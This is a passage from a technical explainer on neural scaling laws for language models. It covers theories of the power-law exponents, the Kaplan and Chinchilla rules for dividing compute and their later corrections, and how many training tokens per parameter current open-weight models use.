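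The exponent also depends on whether the model grows along with the data. For translation, Hestness and colleagues got exponents of 0.30 and 0.36 with models of fixed size, after allowing for the error at which each model would level off. When they chose the best model size for each amount of data and fitted a plain power law, the exponent was 0.128. Barkeshli and colleagues report an exponent of about 0.5 for small language models of fixed size, which is compatible with 0.095 because the two figures come from different experiments.

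Another choice is the learning rate, which sets how much each training step adjusts the parameters. Developers usually raise it at the start and lower it toward zero by the end. Kaplan and colleagues tried many such schedules on a small model and found little difference between them, as long as the learning rate was high enough overall and fell at the end. The loss varied by about 0.05 between repeated runs. An error of that size at one end of a thousandfold range of data would change the data exponent by only about 0.003.

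A mismatch between the learning rate schedule and the length of the run could matter more, because the loss drops when the learning rate falls at the end. Kaplan and colleagues planned most runs for 250,000 steps, but a model with little data would have stopped improving long before that, while its learning rate was still high. Its loss may therefore have been higher than necessary, which would make the data curve look too steep. They warned that they hadn't tried higher learning rates for short runs.

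The shape of the curve has held up better than the exact numbers. Barkeshli and colleagues compared power laws with exponential curves, in which the loss approaches its minimum much faster. For data, the power law fit with a squared error 50 to 100 times smaller. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a 2026 review for physicists by Lavie, Levi and Kahn, calls the scaling laws a "remarkably consistent" finding but warns that limits on data, model size or compute break the assumptions behind them. *Agentic Large Language Models*, also from 2026, still puts the benefit of doubling the data or the model size at a few percent.

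### Where the line bends

Sometimes the curve flattens because the model is too small. In Hestness and colleagues' speech experiments, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at about 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million stopped at about 860. A network with 87 million stayed close to the power law for much longer. Sun and colleagues gave a similar explanation for an earlier study in which object detection stopped improving with 100 million photographs. The networks in that study were smaller, and all the photographs came from one website, Flickr.

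Poor tuning can produce a similar bend. The error of Hestness and colleagues' language models rose above the line as the training sets grew, and the researchers closed much of the gap by increasing the batch size and the learning rate. If they had stopped at the first result, they could have concluded that more text no longer helped as much.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trends levelling off at the upper end of their data, but calculated that they eventually must. They recommended spending most additional compute on larger models and increasing the data only slowly. Under that approach, the loss predicted by the compute law eventually falls below the minimum that the data law allows for the amount of text used. The two laws conflict at about 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7, though most of these figures could be wrong by a factor of ten.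 They suggested that models might by then have learned everything they reliably can from text.

That much compute is less than three times what GPT-3 used, and the larger Apertus model used seven times that amount. But the conflict depends on adding data slowly, and developers later began to add it much faster, so it doesn't show where the data law itself fails. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that they had no solid theoretical explanation for any of their laws, which made it hard to know when to trust the laws.

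## Why the relation is a power law

Ordinary statistics also produces power laws, but much steeper ones. If someone estimates the bias of a coin from D tosses, the average squared error is proportional to 1/D, so the exponent is 1. Hutter (2021) points out in *Learning Curve Theory* that the error of nearly any model with a fixed number of parameters and plenty of data follows a power law like this, with an exponent of 1 or 1/2 depending on how one measures the error. With an exponent of 1, doubling the data halves the error. In Kaplan and colleagues' fit, language models needed about 1,500 times as much data for the same reduction, so a theory of scaling laws has to explain why their exponent is so small.

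### Fitting a surface in many dimensions

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, start from the idea that a network approximates a smooth function piece by piece. Suppose the function is temperature. Halving the length of each piece takes twice as many pieces along a road, four times as many on a map, eight times as many in a room, and 2ᵈ times as many in d dimensions.

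If N pieces of side s fill a d-dimensional cube, then N = s⁻ᵈ, so s = N^(−1/d). When the function is smooth and each piece is a straight-line fit, the error within a piece is proportional to s². The squared error is then proportional to s⁴, and so is the part of the cross-entropy above its minimum. If the number of pieces grows with the number of parameters, this gives

L ∝ N^(−4/d)

The exponent is 4/d, where d is the number of independent ways the data vary that matter for the task. The exponent is therefore 1 when d is 4 and 0.1 when d is 40. For pictures, d can be far smaller than the number of pixels. Researchers estimate d from the distances between a trained network's internal representations of different inputs.

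Sharma and Kaplan tested the formula by training networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks with 2 to 19 inputs. The measured dimension was almost exactly 4 divided by the exponent. A simple image classifier also fit the formula well. For language, Kaplan and colleagues' parameter exponent of 0.076 implies about 53 dimensions, but the measured dimension for GPT-2 was 90 or more.

This doesn't refute the theory, because 4/d is only a lower bound on the exponent. The exponent can exceed 4/d when a network splits a function into simpler parts. When Sharma and Kaplan added a function of three inputs to one of six, the exponent matched the prediction for six inputs rather than nine. But with 90 dimensions, the theory allows any exponent above 0.044, so the exponent measured for language is a weak test of it.

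*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) applied the same reasoning to data. A large enough model predicts well near its training examples, and the distance from a new input to the nearest example shrinks as D^(−1/d). The exponent for data should therefore also be about 4/d. Experiments with artificial data agreed, but the relationship was less clear for real images. Merging the 100 categories of an image dataset into broader ones left the data exponent unchanged, while adding noise to the images changed it considerably. The exponent therefore seems to depend more on the images than on the categories the network must predict.

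Bahri and colleagues call this kind of scaling "resolution-limited". It applies to whichever input is the bottleneck. If a small model has plenty of data, its size limits how low the loss can go, and more data shrinks the gap to that limit with an exponent of 1, as in the coin example. They call this "variance-limited" scaling. *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) explains that the two occur together, with the resolution-limited exponent applying to the bottleneck and the variance-limited one to the other input. A developer who measures how data helps a small model could therefore greatly overestimate the exponent for a large one.

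A more basic difficulty with applying this theory to text is that tokens are separate symbols. Barkeshli and colleagues note that sequences of them have no obvious smooth surface for a network to fit.

### Learning common things first

Hutter's explanation needs no surface. A learner memorizes facts, answers correctly about any fact it has already met, and fails on all the others. Suppose that the k-th most common fact comes up with probability

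p(k) ∝ k^(−(1 + a))

where a is a positive number. Word frequencies roughly follow such a power law, known as Zipf's law. After D examples, the learner has probably met the facts for which D × p(k) is at least 1. The rarest of these has rank

n ∝ D^(1/(1 + a))

The error is the total probability of all the facts beyond rank n. Adding up their probabilities gives something proportional to n⁻ᵃ, so

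error ∝ D^(−a/(1 + a))

With a = 1, the most common fact comes up 61% of the time and the exponent is 1/2:

| Examples | Facts probably learned | Chance that the next question is about another fact |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 | 8% |
| 10,000 | 77 | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 779 | 0.08% |

The data exponent of 0.095 in Kaplan and colleagues' fit requires a = 0.105. With ten times the data, the learner then picks up about eight times as many facts, but the new ones are so rare that the error falls by only 20%.

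The result depends on there always being rarer facts to learn. If there are only m facts, all equally common, the error falls exponentially, roughly as e^(−D/m). Hutter also found that the exponent is 1 if frequencies fall off exponentially with rank; small exponents come from a long tail of rare facts.

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) extended this from facts to skills, such as continuing a numbered list. They assumed that a network learns each skill completely or not at all, starting with the most frequent, and that every skill takes the same number of parameters. The number of skills the network learns is then proportional to N, so the parameter exponent is a, while the data exponent is still a/(1 + a).

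They first tested this on an artificial problem with 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. In each, the network had to decide whether three particular bits in a string contained an odd number of ones. It learned each subtask abruptly, but the average loss fell smoothly because it learned them at different times. The predicted exponents were less accurate. With a = 0.4, the predicted exponent for the fall in loss with training steps was 0.29, but the measured exponent was 0.45.

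For language, Michaud and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open models of different sizes. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouped them by which parameters seemed to matter for each prediction. Many of the groups corresponded to recognizable skills. If skill frequencies explain the scaling law, group size plotted against rank on logarithmic axes should have a slope of −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, which they considered close enough because the uncertainty was at least 0.2. But on the artificial problem, where the true slope was −1.4, the same method gave −1.1, so it is too inaccurate for the language result to provide much support for the explanation.

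The predicted relation between the two exponents fits no better. It predicts a data exponent of 0.071 from a parameter exponent of 0.076, but Kaplan and colleagues measured 0.095. Michaud and colleagues compared exponents from many studies and found them too messy to show whether the relation holds. They also found that predictions for most tokens improve gradually as models grow, and conceded that a smooth process might be a simpler explanation than many separate skills.

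Real skills also depend on one another. *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) describes data generated by nested rules, somewhat like a grammar, for which the learning curve is S-shaped rather than a power law.

The surface and skill accounts may be compatible. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) presents a model that reduces to one or the other in different limits. In this model, a network learns many skills gradually and in parallel.

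### Predicting the exponent from text

Until 2026, no theory could calculate the exponent for a language model from measurements of its training text. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) calculate it from two measured quantities, β and γ. They find that the correlation between two tokens weakens roughly as n^(−β), where n is the distance between them. The model's uncertainty about the next token falls towards its minimum roughly as n^(−γ), where n is the number of preceding tokens it uses.

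The derivation has three steps:

1. A sample of D tokens contains random noise of about D^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations only out to the distance where n^(−β) equals D^(−1/2).
2. Solving for n gives a usable context of D^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. If the model quickly learns to make good use of that context, the loss above the irreducible loss falls as n^(−γ), which is D^(−γ/(2β)).

More data helps mainly because it lets the model learn from words further back.

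| Text | β | γ | Predicted data exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories (children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4) | 0.88 | 0.325 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText (Wikipedia articles) | 0.94 | 0.265 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times the data should make the usable context 3.7 times as long and cut the loss above the irreducible loss by 35%.

Cagnetta and colleagues then trained models from scratch on samples of different sizes. On WikiText, the measured exponent agreed with the prediction within the margin of error across all eight points in the fit. On TinyStories, it agreed for up to ten of the first twelve points. This is a much stronger test than the earlier ones because they didn't adjust any number to make the theory fit. They did need trained models to estimate γ, so the prediction doesn't come entirely from the text. But several different network designs gave similar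 values, so γ seems to be a property of the text.

### Power laws without power laws in the data

In both the skill account and Cagnetta and colleagues' theory, the scaling law comes from a power law in the data. To test whether a power law in the data is necessary, Barkeshli and colleagues generated data without one. They connected about 8,000 points at random with about 50,000 links, then produced sequences by moving from each point to a randomly chosen neighbor. No point is much more common than the others, and correlations decay exponentially. Small two-layer language models trained to predict the next point still showed power-law scaling in both parameters and data.

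They then moved step by step toward real language. The simplest text came from a model that chooses each token by looking only at the one before it, and the next two kinds came from small neural networks. These are the exponents for the loss above the irreducible loss, with the same training setup throughout:

| Sequences | Parameter exponent | Data exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Random walks | 1.03 | 0.75 |
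| Text from token pairs | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Text from a one-layer network | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Text from a two-layer network | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Real web text | 0.50 | 0.41 |

The random-walk result rules out skill frequencies as a complete explanation of why scaling laws are power laws. Skill frequencies could still help explain why the exponents for language are small. For random walks, counting how often each point follows another would give a data exponent of 1, and an exponent of 0.75 is not far from that. However, a network in which a few points have very many connections gave results similar to the random one, even though it contains a power law. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that power laws might also arise inside the model during training.

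### Exponents set by the network

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) argues that the network's design fixes the exponents. Its explanation of the data exponent starts with the softmax, the function that turns a language model's internal scores into probabilities. The softmax gives a probability of 100% only if one score is infinitely far above the rest, so the model has to keep widening that gap to get closer to 100%.

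Let s be the typical size of the scores. Once s is large, nearly all of the remaining loss comes from close calls, and their share is proportional to 1/s. Training increases s at a rate proportional to the slope of the loss, which scales as 1/s², so after t steps s has grown as t^(1/3) and the loss has fallen as t^(−1/3). In a single pass through the data, the number of steps is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the data exponent is also 1/3.

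The explanation for model size combines two effects. A network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other, and this interference is inversely proportional to the network's width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports this effect for a wide range of feature frequencies. Errors also average out across layers, which makes them inversely proportional to depth. The number of parameters grows as width squared times depth, so if width and depth increase in proportion to each other, the parameter exponent is also 1/3.

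Published fits to the losses of DeepMind's Chinchilla models give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of 1/3. In *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026) also found scores growing at about the predicted rate in Pythia, though these were scores in the attention softmaxes, not in the softmax that outputs the next token. But when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla losses separately for each model size, they got data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6. A matching exponent also doesn't identify its cause. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives this warning about the evidence on width.

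The universal exponent of 1/3 also conflicts with Cagnetta and colleagues' results, in which the exponent depends on the text. Their models had enough parameters and compute to be limited only by data, while in a single pass, less data also means fewer training steps. But a model limited only by data should do at least as well as one that is also limited by steps. If the first model's loss above the irreducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.14, a single pass through the same kind of text can't keep improving with an exponent of 1/3 forever.

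### How far the lines extend

The exponent probably depends on both the data and the network. Cagnetta and colleagues got different exponents from different texts, and they expect shallow networks to do worse than deep ones. In Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments, the parameter exponent for web text fell from 0.50 to 0.35 under a different training setup. A developer who changes either the data or the network should therefore measure the exponent again.

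If the surface account is right, the loss should improve smoothly over any range a developer can reach, because halving the size of the pieces in 53 dimensions takes 2⁵³, or about 9 million billion, times as many parameters. The line could still bend before the loss reaches its irreducible level. A sheet of paper seems two-dimensional until you divide it into pieces smaller than its thickness. If data has thin extra dimensions like this, the exponent falls once a model is large enough to divide the data that finely.

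In the skill account, the power law holds as long as there are ever rarer skills left to learn. If the number of skills is finite, a model that has learned nearly all of them improves faster than the power law predicts.

Liu and Gore think that better text can lower the whole loss curve, but that only a different kind of network could make it steeper. They also think that training steps limit pretraining more than the supply of new text does, so further passes through old text could keep lowering the loss if the text is varied enough.

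Cagnetta and colleagues' theory suggests that the power law could bend in two places. One is where the usable context reaches the longest text the model can process. The other is where the correlations between tokens start to weaken at a different rate with distance. In WikiText this happens at about 32 tokens, so the exponent should change once there is enough data to learn from words further back than that. The experiments covered only a few tens of tokens of usable context, while current models can process more than 100,000 tokens at once and train on trillions.

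## Dividing compute between model size and data

A developer with a fixed number of chips for a fixed number of months has a fixed amount of compute. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, a model with twice as many parameters can then train on only half as many tokens. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, spent 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP on Gopher, its large language model of 2021. These are some of the models it could have trained instead:

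| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 96 billion | 0.1 |
| 280 billion | 343 billion | 1.2 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| 10 billion | 9.6 trillion | 960 |

The largest model has too many parameters to train well on so little text, and the smallest has too few to benefit from most of its text. The compute-optimal model is somewhere in between.

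### The case for a larger model

Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most additional compute should go into a larger model, writing that "big models may be more important than big data." In their fit, the best number of parameters grows with compute C as C⁰·⁷³ and the number of tokens as C⁰·²⁷, so with ten times the compute, the best model is 5.4 times as large but trains on only 1.9 times as much data. Larger models needed fewer tokens to reach a given loss, so the way to reach a low loss with the least compute was to train a very large model and stop long before it had finished improving.

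Developers followed this advice. Gopher had 280 billion parameters, 60% more than GPT-3, but trained on the same number of tokens, 300 billion. Megatron-Turing NLG, a model from Microsoft and Nvidia, had 530 billion parameters and trained on 270 billion tokens. From GPT-3 to Megatron-Turing NLG, model size tripled in about two years while the amount of training data stayed almost the same, so the improvement in language models over that period didn't come from more training text.

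### The Chinchilla experiments

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, reached a very different answer. They worked at DeepMind and trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then estimated the best division of compute in three ways:

1. They trained models of each size for four different lengths of time. For each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they looked up which model had the lowest loss at that point.
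2. They chose nine amounts of compute and trained models of many sizes with each. Plotted against model size, the loss for each amount formed a valley, and they fitted a parabola to find the bottom.
3. They fitted a single formula for the loss, with parameters and tokens as inputs, to the final losses from all these runs. They then calculated which combination gave the lowest loss.

| Method | Exponent for parameters | Exponent for tokens |
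|---|---|---|
| Lowest loss at each amount of compute | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Valleys at fixed compute | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| Fitted formula | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 0.27 |

All three methods imply that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. The first two give a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter for both small and large models. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated the second method on a different set of web pages and on computer code, and found similar exponents.

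To test the result, they trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute as Gopher. It had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla had a lower loss than Gopher on all 19 kinds of text in a standard test collection. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, it scored 67.6% against Gopher's 60.0%. Forecasters had expected the best score to reach only 63.4% by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

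Chinchilla and Gopher differed in other ways too. By the formula 6ND, Chinchilla used 17% more compute. It also had a better training algorithm, and its larger training set was more likely to contain some of the test text. But a smaller experiment, with 10²¹ FLOP for each model, gave the same result. A model with 2.8 billion parameters beat one with 4.7 billion, which was about the best size according to Kaplan and colleagues' law.

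DeepMind trained Gopher and Chinchilla on the same collection of text, in slightly different proportions, but left most of it unused when training Gopher. Chinchilla's additional data therefore came from text DeepMind already had, not from growth of the web.

### The formula for the loss

The third method uses the formula that people usually mean by the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss. The next term is the loss that comes from having a limited number of parameters, and the last is the loss that comes from training on a limited number of tokens. For Gopher, this gives

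1.69 + 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)⁰·³⁴ + 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)⁰·²⁸ ≈ 1.99

| Part of the loss | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| From limited model size | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| From limited data | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Total | 1.99 | 1.94 |

The shortage of data accounted for 0.25 of the 0.30 that DeepMind could in principle have removed from Gopher's loss. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss of 1.94, no better than Chinchilla's. Compared with Gopher, Chinchilla's smaller size raised its predicted loss by 0.03, while its extra data lowered it by 0.09.

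The best division of compute follows from the formula with a little calculus. Since D = C/(6N), the loss depends only on N once C is fixed:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At the best division, the two removable parts of the loss are equal after multiplying each by its own exponent. For Gopher, the left side is 0.018 and the right side is 0.070, so moving compute from parameters to data would have lowered the loss. Solving for N and D gives

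N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β))

D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β))

where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β)). If α and β are equal, both powers are 1/2, and the ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale.

### What the replication corrected

With the published constants, the left side of the condition is 0.028 for Chinchilla and the right side is 0.046, so Chinchilla also had too little data by DeepMind's own formula. With exponents to four decimal places, the formula's best split of Gopher's compute is about 40 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens. That is 59 tokens per parameter, three times the ratio from the other two methods.

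Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found out why. They worked at Epoch AI and didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the runs from a chart in the paper, reading each loss from the color of its dot. Their fit to these points was

L = 1.82 + 482/N⁰·³⁴⁷⁸ + 2,085/D⁰·³⁶⁵⁸

The original fit had two mistakes. DeepMind rounded the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which makes the data term 13% too large at 100 billion tokens. The fitting program also stopped before it found the best constants, because it averaged the errors across runs instead of adding them up. Hoffmann's team confirmed the second mistake, which also explains why their interval for the parameter exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was so narrow. An interval that narrow would have taken about 600,000 training runs to justify.

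With the corrected constants and Gopher's compute, the best model has 72 billion parameters and trains on 1.3 trillion tokens. These figures nearly match Chinchilla's and agree with the first two methods.

The correction weakens the case against Gopher a little. The predicted losses become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, which roughly halves the gap. A model trained on only 300 billion tokens could now match Chinchilla, but it would need about 2.2 trillion parameters, eight times as many as Gopher. Limited data still accounts for more of Gopher's reducible loss than limited model size does, at 0.13 against 0.05.

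The formula can barely resolve differences this small. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, fitted it to the Chinchilla runs that used less compute and predicted the loss of the tenth that used the most, with a typical error of about 2%, or roughly 0.05. They also point out that the formula can't describe held-out loss getting worse when a model is too large for its data. Barkeshli and colleagues found that the formula often fits measured losses much worse than a small neural network does, and they recommend replacing it. *Skaling* (2026) combines it with part of Kaplan and colleagues' formula. In one large collection of runs, this cuts the error in predictions for larger models or larger training sets by more than half. The evidence for equal growth is stronger than the evidence for any particular set of constants, because the first two methods don't use the formula.

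### Why Kaplan and colleagues got a different answer

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the latter's learning rate schedule, which was too long for the shorter training runs. Later experiments found that the schedule explains very little of the difference.

A large part of the difference between the Kaplan and Chinchilla scaling laws comes from how the two groups counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues left out embedding parameters. This hardly matters in a large model but matters a lot in a small one, and their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) estimates that a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters has about 10 million embedding parameters, and a model with 1 million non-embedding parameters has nearly 5 million.

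Suppose the true rule is equal growth, and a developer goes from the smaller of these two models to the larger. The total number of parameters grows 3.5-fold, so the tokens should too. A researcher who leaves out the embeddings sees a tenfold increase in parameters and a 35-fold increase in compute. Since 35⁰·⁶⁵ ≈ 10, the exponent looks like 0.65 instead of 0.50. Leaving out the embeddings also understates the compute that small models use, so it changes which model seems best for a given amount of compute. Pearce and Song simulated the whole procedure, using the Chinchilla law and Kaplan and colleagues' range of model sizes, and got exponents of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five tiny models and got 0.49 when they counted all the parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

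In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan and colleagues' result, then tested the possible causes of the discrepancy by correcting them one after another. They used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. Kaplan and colleagues' own exponent was 0.88 before they adjusted it for batch size and 0.73 afterward.

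| Setup | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute of the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shortening the warmup | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning rate schedule to each run | 0.57 |
| Tuning the batch size and learning rate for each model | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues didn't count the arithmetic in the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a score for every possible token. In the smallest models, this layer accounts for most of the arithmetic. Their warmup, the period at the start of training when the learning rate rises from zero, lasted 1.6 billion tokens, longer than the entire best training run for some small models. Those models needed extra tokens to get past the warmup, so small models seemed to need more data than they did. The batch size was fixed at about half a million tokens, so the best runs for small models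 also had only a few hundred updates.

Matching the learning rate schedule to each run, the correction that Hoffmann and colleagues had thought so important, moved the exponent by only 0.03. The final setup in the table reached 0.50 with a learning rate that never fell at all after the warmup. (The loss itself was still lower with a falling learning rate.)

Most of these problems affect small models much more than large ones. Kaplan and colleagues measured well enough to show that loss falls smoothly, but they extrapolated from small models whose sizes and training compute they had partly miscounted. The mistake wasted a lot of compute. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that switching to the Chinchilla division helped a model on the scale of GPT-2 as much as 1.75 times more compute would have, and one on the scale of PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022,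 as much as 4 times more.

### How much data a larger budget needs

With 20 tokens per parameter, C = 120N², so N = √(C/120) and D = 20N. Data therefore grows as the square root of compute, so a hundred times the compute needs ten times the data. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, it would need only 3.5 times the data.

For a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about 170 times Chinchilla's compute,

N = √(10²⁶/120) ≈ 9.1 × 10¹¹

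D = 20 × 9.1 × 10¹¹ ≈ 1.8 × 10¹³

The best model has about 0.9 trillion parameters and trains on 18 trillion tokens.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion |
| 10²⁵ | 290 billion | 5.8 trillion |
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion |
| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion |

The bottom row would need more distinct text than the usable part of the indexed web probably contains.

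For 10²⁶ FLOP, Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants give 1.0 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens. DeepMind's original constants give 0.4 trillion parameters and 39 trillion tokens, more than twice as much data.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter may not suit every dataset, either. Besiroglu and colleagues cite work by the Chinese company DeepSeek, which found that the best ratio is lower for better data. Porian and colleagues tried one of the same datasets and got a result much closer to 20. They suspect DeepSeek repeated some of the data in its experiment.

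In this calculation, the amount of data needed depends on the compute available. If the supply of text doubled and the compute stayed the same, the best model would still train on the same number of tokens, though the developer could choose better ones.

### Why developers overtrain

The rule of 20 tokens per parameter minimizes the loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but it doesn't account for the compute used to run the model afterward. A model with N parameters takes about 2N operations to process or generate a token, so halving N halves the compute needed to run it. For a popular chatbot, the compute used to run the model can matter more than the compute used to train it.

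The corrected formula shows what overtraining costs. Suppose a developer wants Chinchilla's loss from a smaller model:

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 1× |
| 35 billion | 3.6 trillion | 104 | 1.3× |
| 17.5 billion | 29 trillion | 1,700 | 5.2× |

Training a model half Chinchilla's size to the same loss takes 30% more compute, or about 1.8 × 10²³ extra FLOP. The smaller model then uses 7 × 10¹⁰ fewer operations for each token it processes in use, so it saves compute overall after about 2.5 trillion tokens. Halving the size again would take much more extra training compute and save less per token. By the same formula, no model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could reach Chinchilla's loss, however much data it trained on.

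Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of running the trained model to the Chinchilla law and concluded that developers who expect around a billion requests should train smaller models for longer than the original rule recommends. They also trained 47 models, with up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, and found that more data kept improving them even at that ratio. But a formula fitted only to runs with ordinary ratios overestimated how much the extra tokens would help, so the 29 trillion tokens in the table may be too few. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula predicts loss at other ratios less reliably when it is fitted to runs that all have the same ratio of tokens to parameters, and that Kaplan and colleagues' formula does even worse.

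A developer with 10²⁶ FLOP who used 200 tokens per parameter instead of 20 would train a model with 290 billion parameters on 58 trillion tokens, more tokens than any developer is known to have used.

### Mixtures of experts and current ratios

Chinchilla is a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Most of the largest open-weight models (models that anyone can download) are now mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Their ratio of tokens to parameters can therefore be calculated using either total or active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. That is 22 tokens per total parameter and 400 per active parameter, according to Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter*, a table of open-weight models.

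The training cost depends on the active parameters, but the inactive ones also store what the model has learned, which pushes the best ratio of tokens to active parameters above 20. For example, if the extra experts make a model as good as a dense one with four times its active parameters, the part of the loss from limited model size is smaller. By the corrected formula, the best choice then has about half as many active parameters and twice as many tokens, which raises the ratio from 20 to about 77. The real effect depends on the design of the model, and neither of the two ratios can be compared directly with Chinchilla's.

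The figures below come mostly from Tramel's list of open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro's parameter counts are from the company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Model | Released | Parameters: total / active (billions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter: total / active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 2025 | 70 / 70 | 15 | 214 / 214 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 | 27 / 27 | 14 | 519 / 519 |
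| Qwen3 235B | 2025 | 235 / 22 | 36 | 153 / 1,640 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1,000 / 32 | 15.5 | 16 / 480 |
| GLM-4.5 | 2025 | 355 / 32 | 23 | 65 / 720 |
| Trinity Large | 2025 | 400 / 13 | 17 | 43 / 1,310 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2026 | 1,000 / 32 | 30.5 | 31 / 950 |
| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 / 40 | 28.5 | 38 / 710 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 2026 | 1,600 / 49 | 33 | 21 / 670 |

Most of these models were trained on 500 to 1,600 tokens per active parameter, or 25 to 80 times the Chinchilla ratio. Smaller models have much higher ratios, because developers often reuse a training set they prepared for a large model. Alibaba trained the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, on 60,000 tokens per parameter, using the same 36 trillion tokens as for the largest. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training data to active parameters in such models grew 3.1-fold a year from 2022 to 2025.

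DeepSeek V4-Pro used about 10²⁵ FLOP in training by the formula 6ND, with its active parameters as N. A compute-optimal dense model with the same compute would have about 280 billion parameters and train on 5.7 trillion tokens. DeepSeek used nearly six times as much data to train a model that needs about a sixth as much compute per token to run.

Token counts from different developers aren't perfectly comparable. Motif 3 was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokenizer can put several words into one token. With other tokenizers, the same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Motif 3* (2026).

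The ratio also doesn't account for the quality of the text. In September 2026, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which activates 8 or 16 billion parameters per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that after pretraining, the model performed about as well as V4-Pro, which activates 49 billion. DeepSeek attributes this partly to better selection of the training data.

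## Training when new text runs short: repetition and synthetic data

The compute-optimal amount of text grows as the square root of compute, so a developer whose compute quadruples every year needs twice as much text each year. The web grows by only about 3% a year, according to the figures used in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). If compute keeps quadrupling every year, developers will eventually have to get more out of the text they already have.

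The largest open-weight models haven't yet run short of new text. A dense model sized by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter would need about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train once on DeepSeek V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens, over 30 times the compute DeepSeek used. But text is already scarce in many languages. A large web dataset contains only about 100 million usable tokens of Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian, according to *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023).

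### What a repeated token is worth

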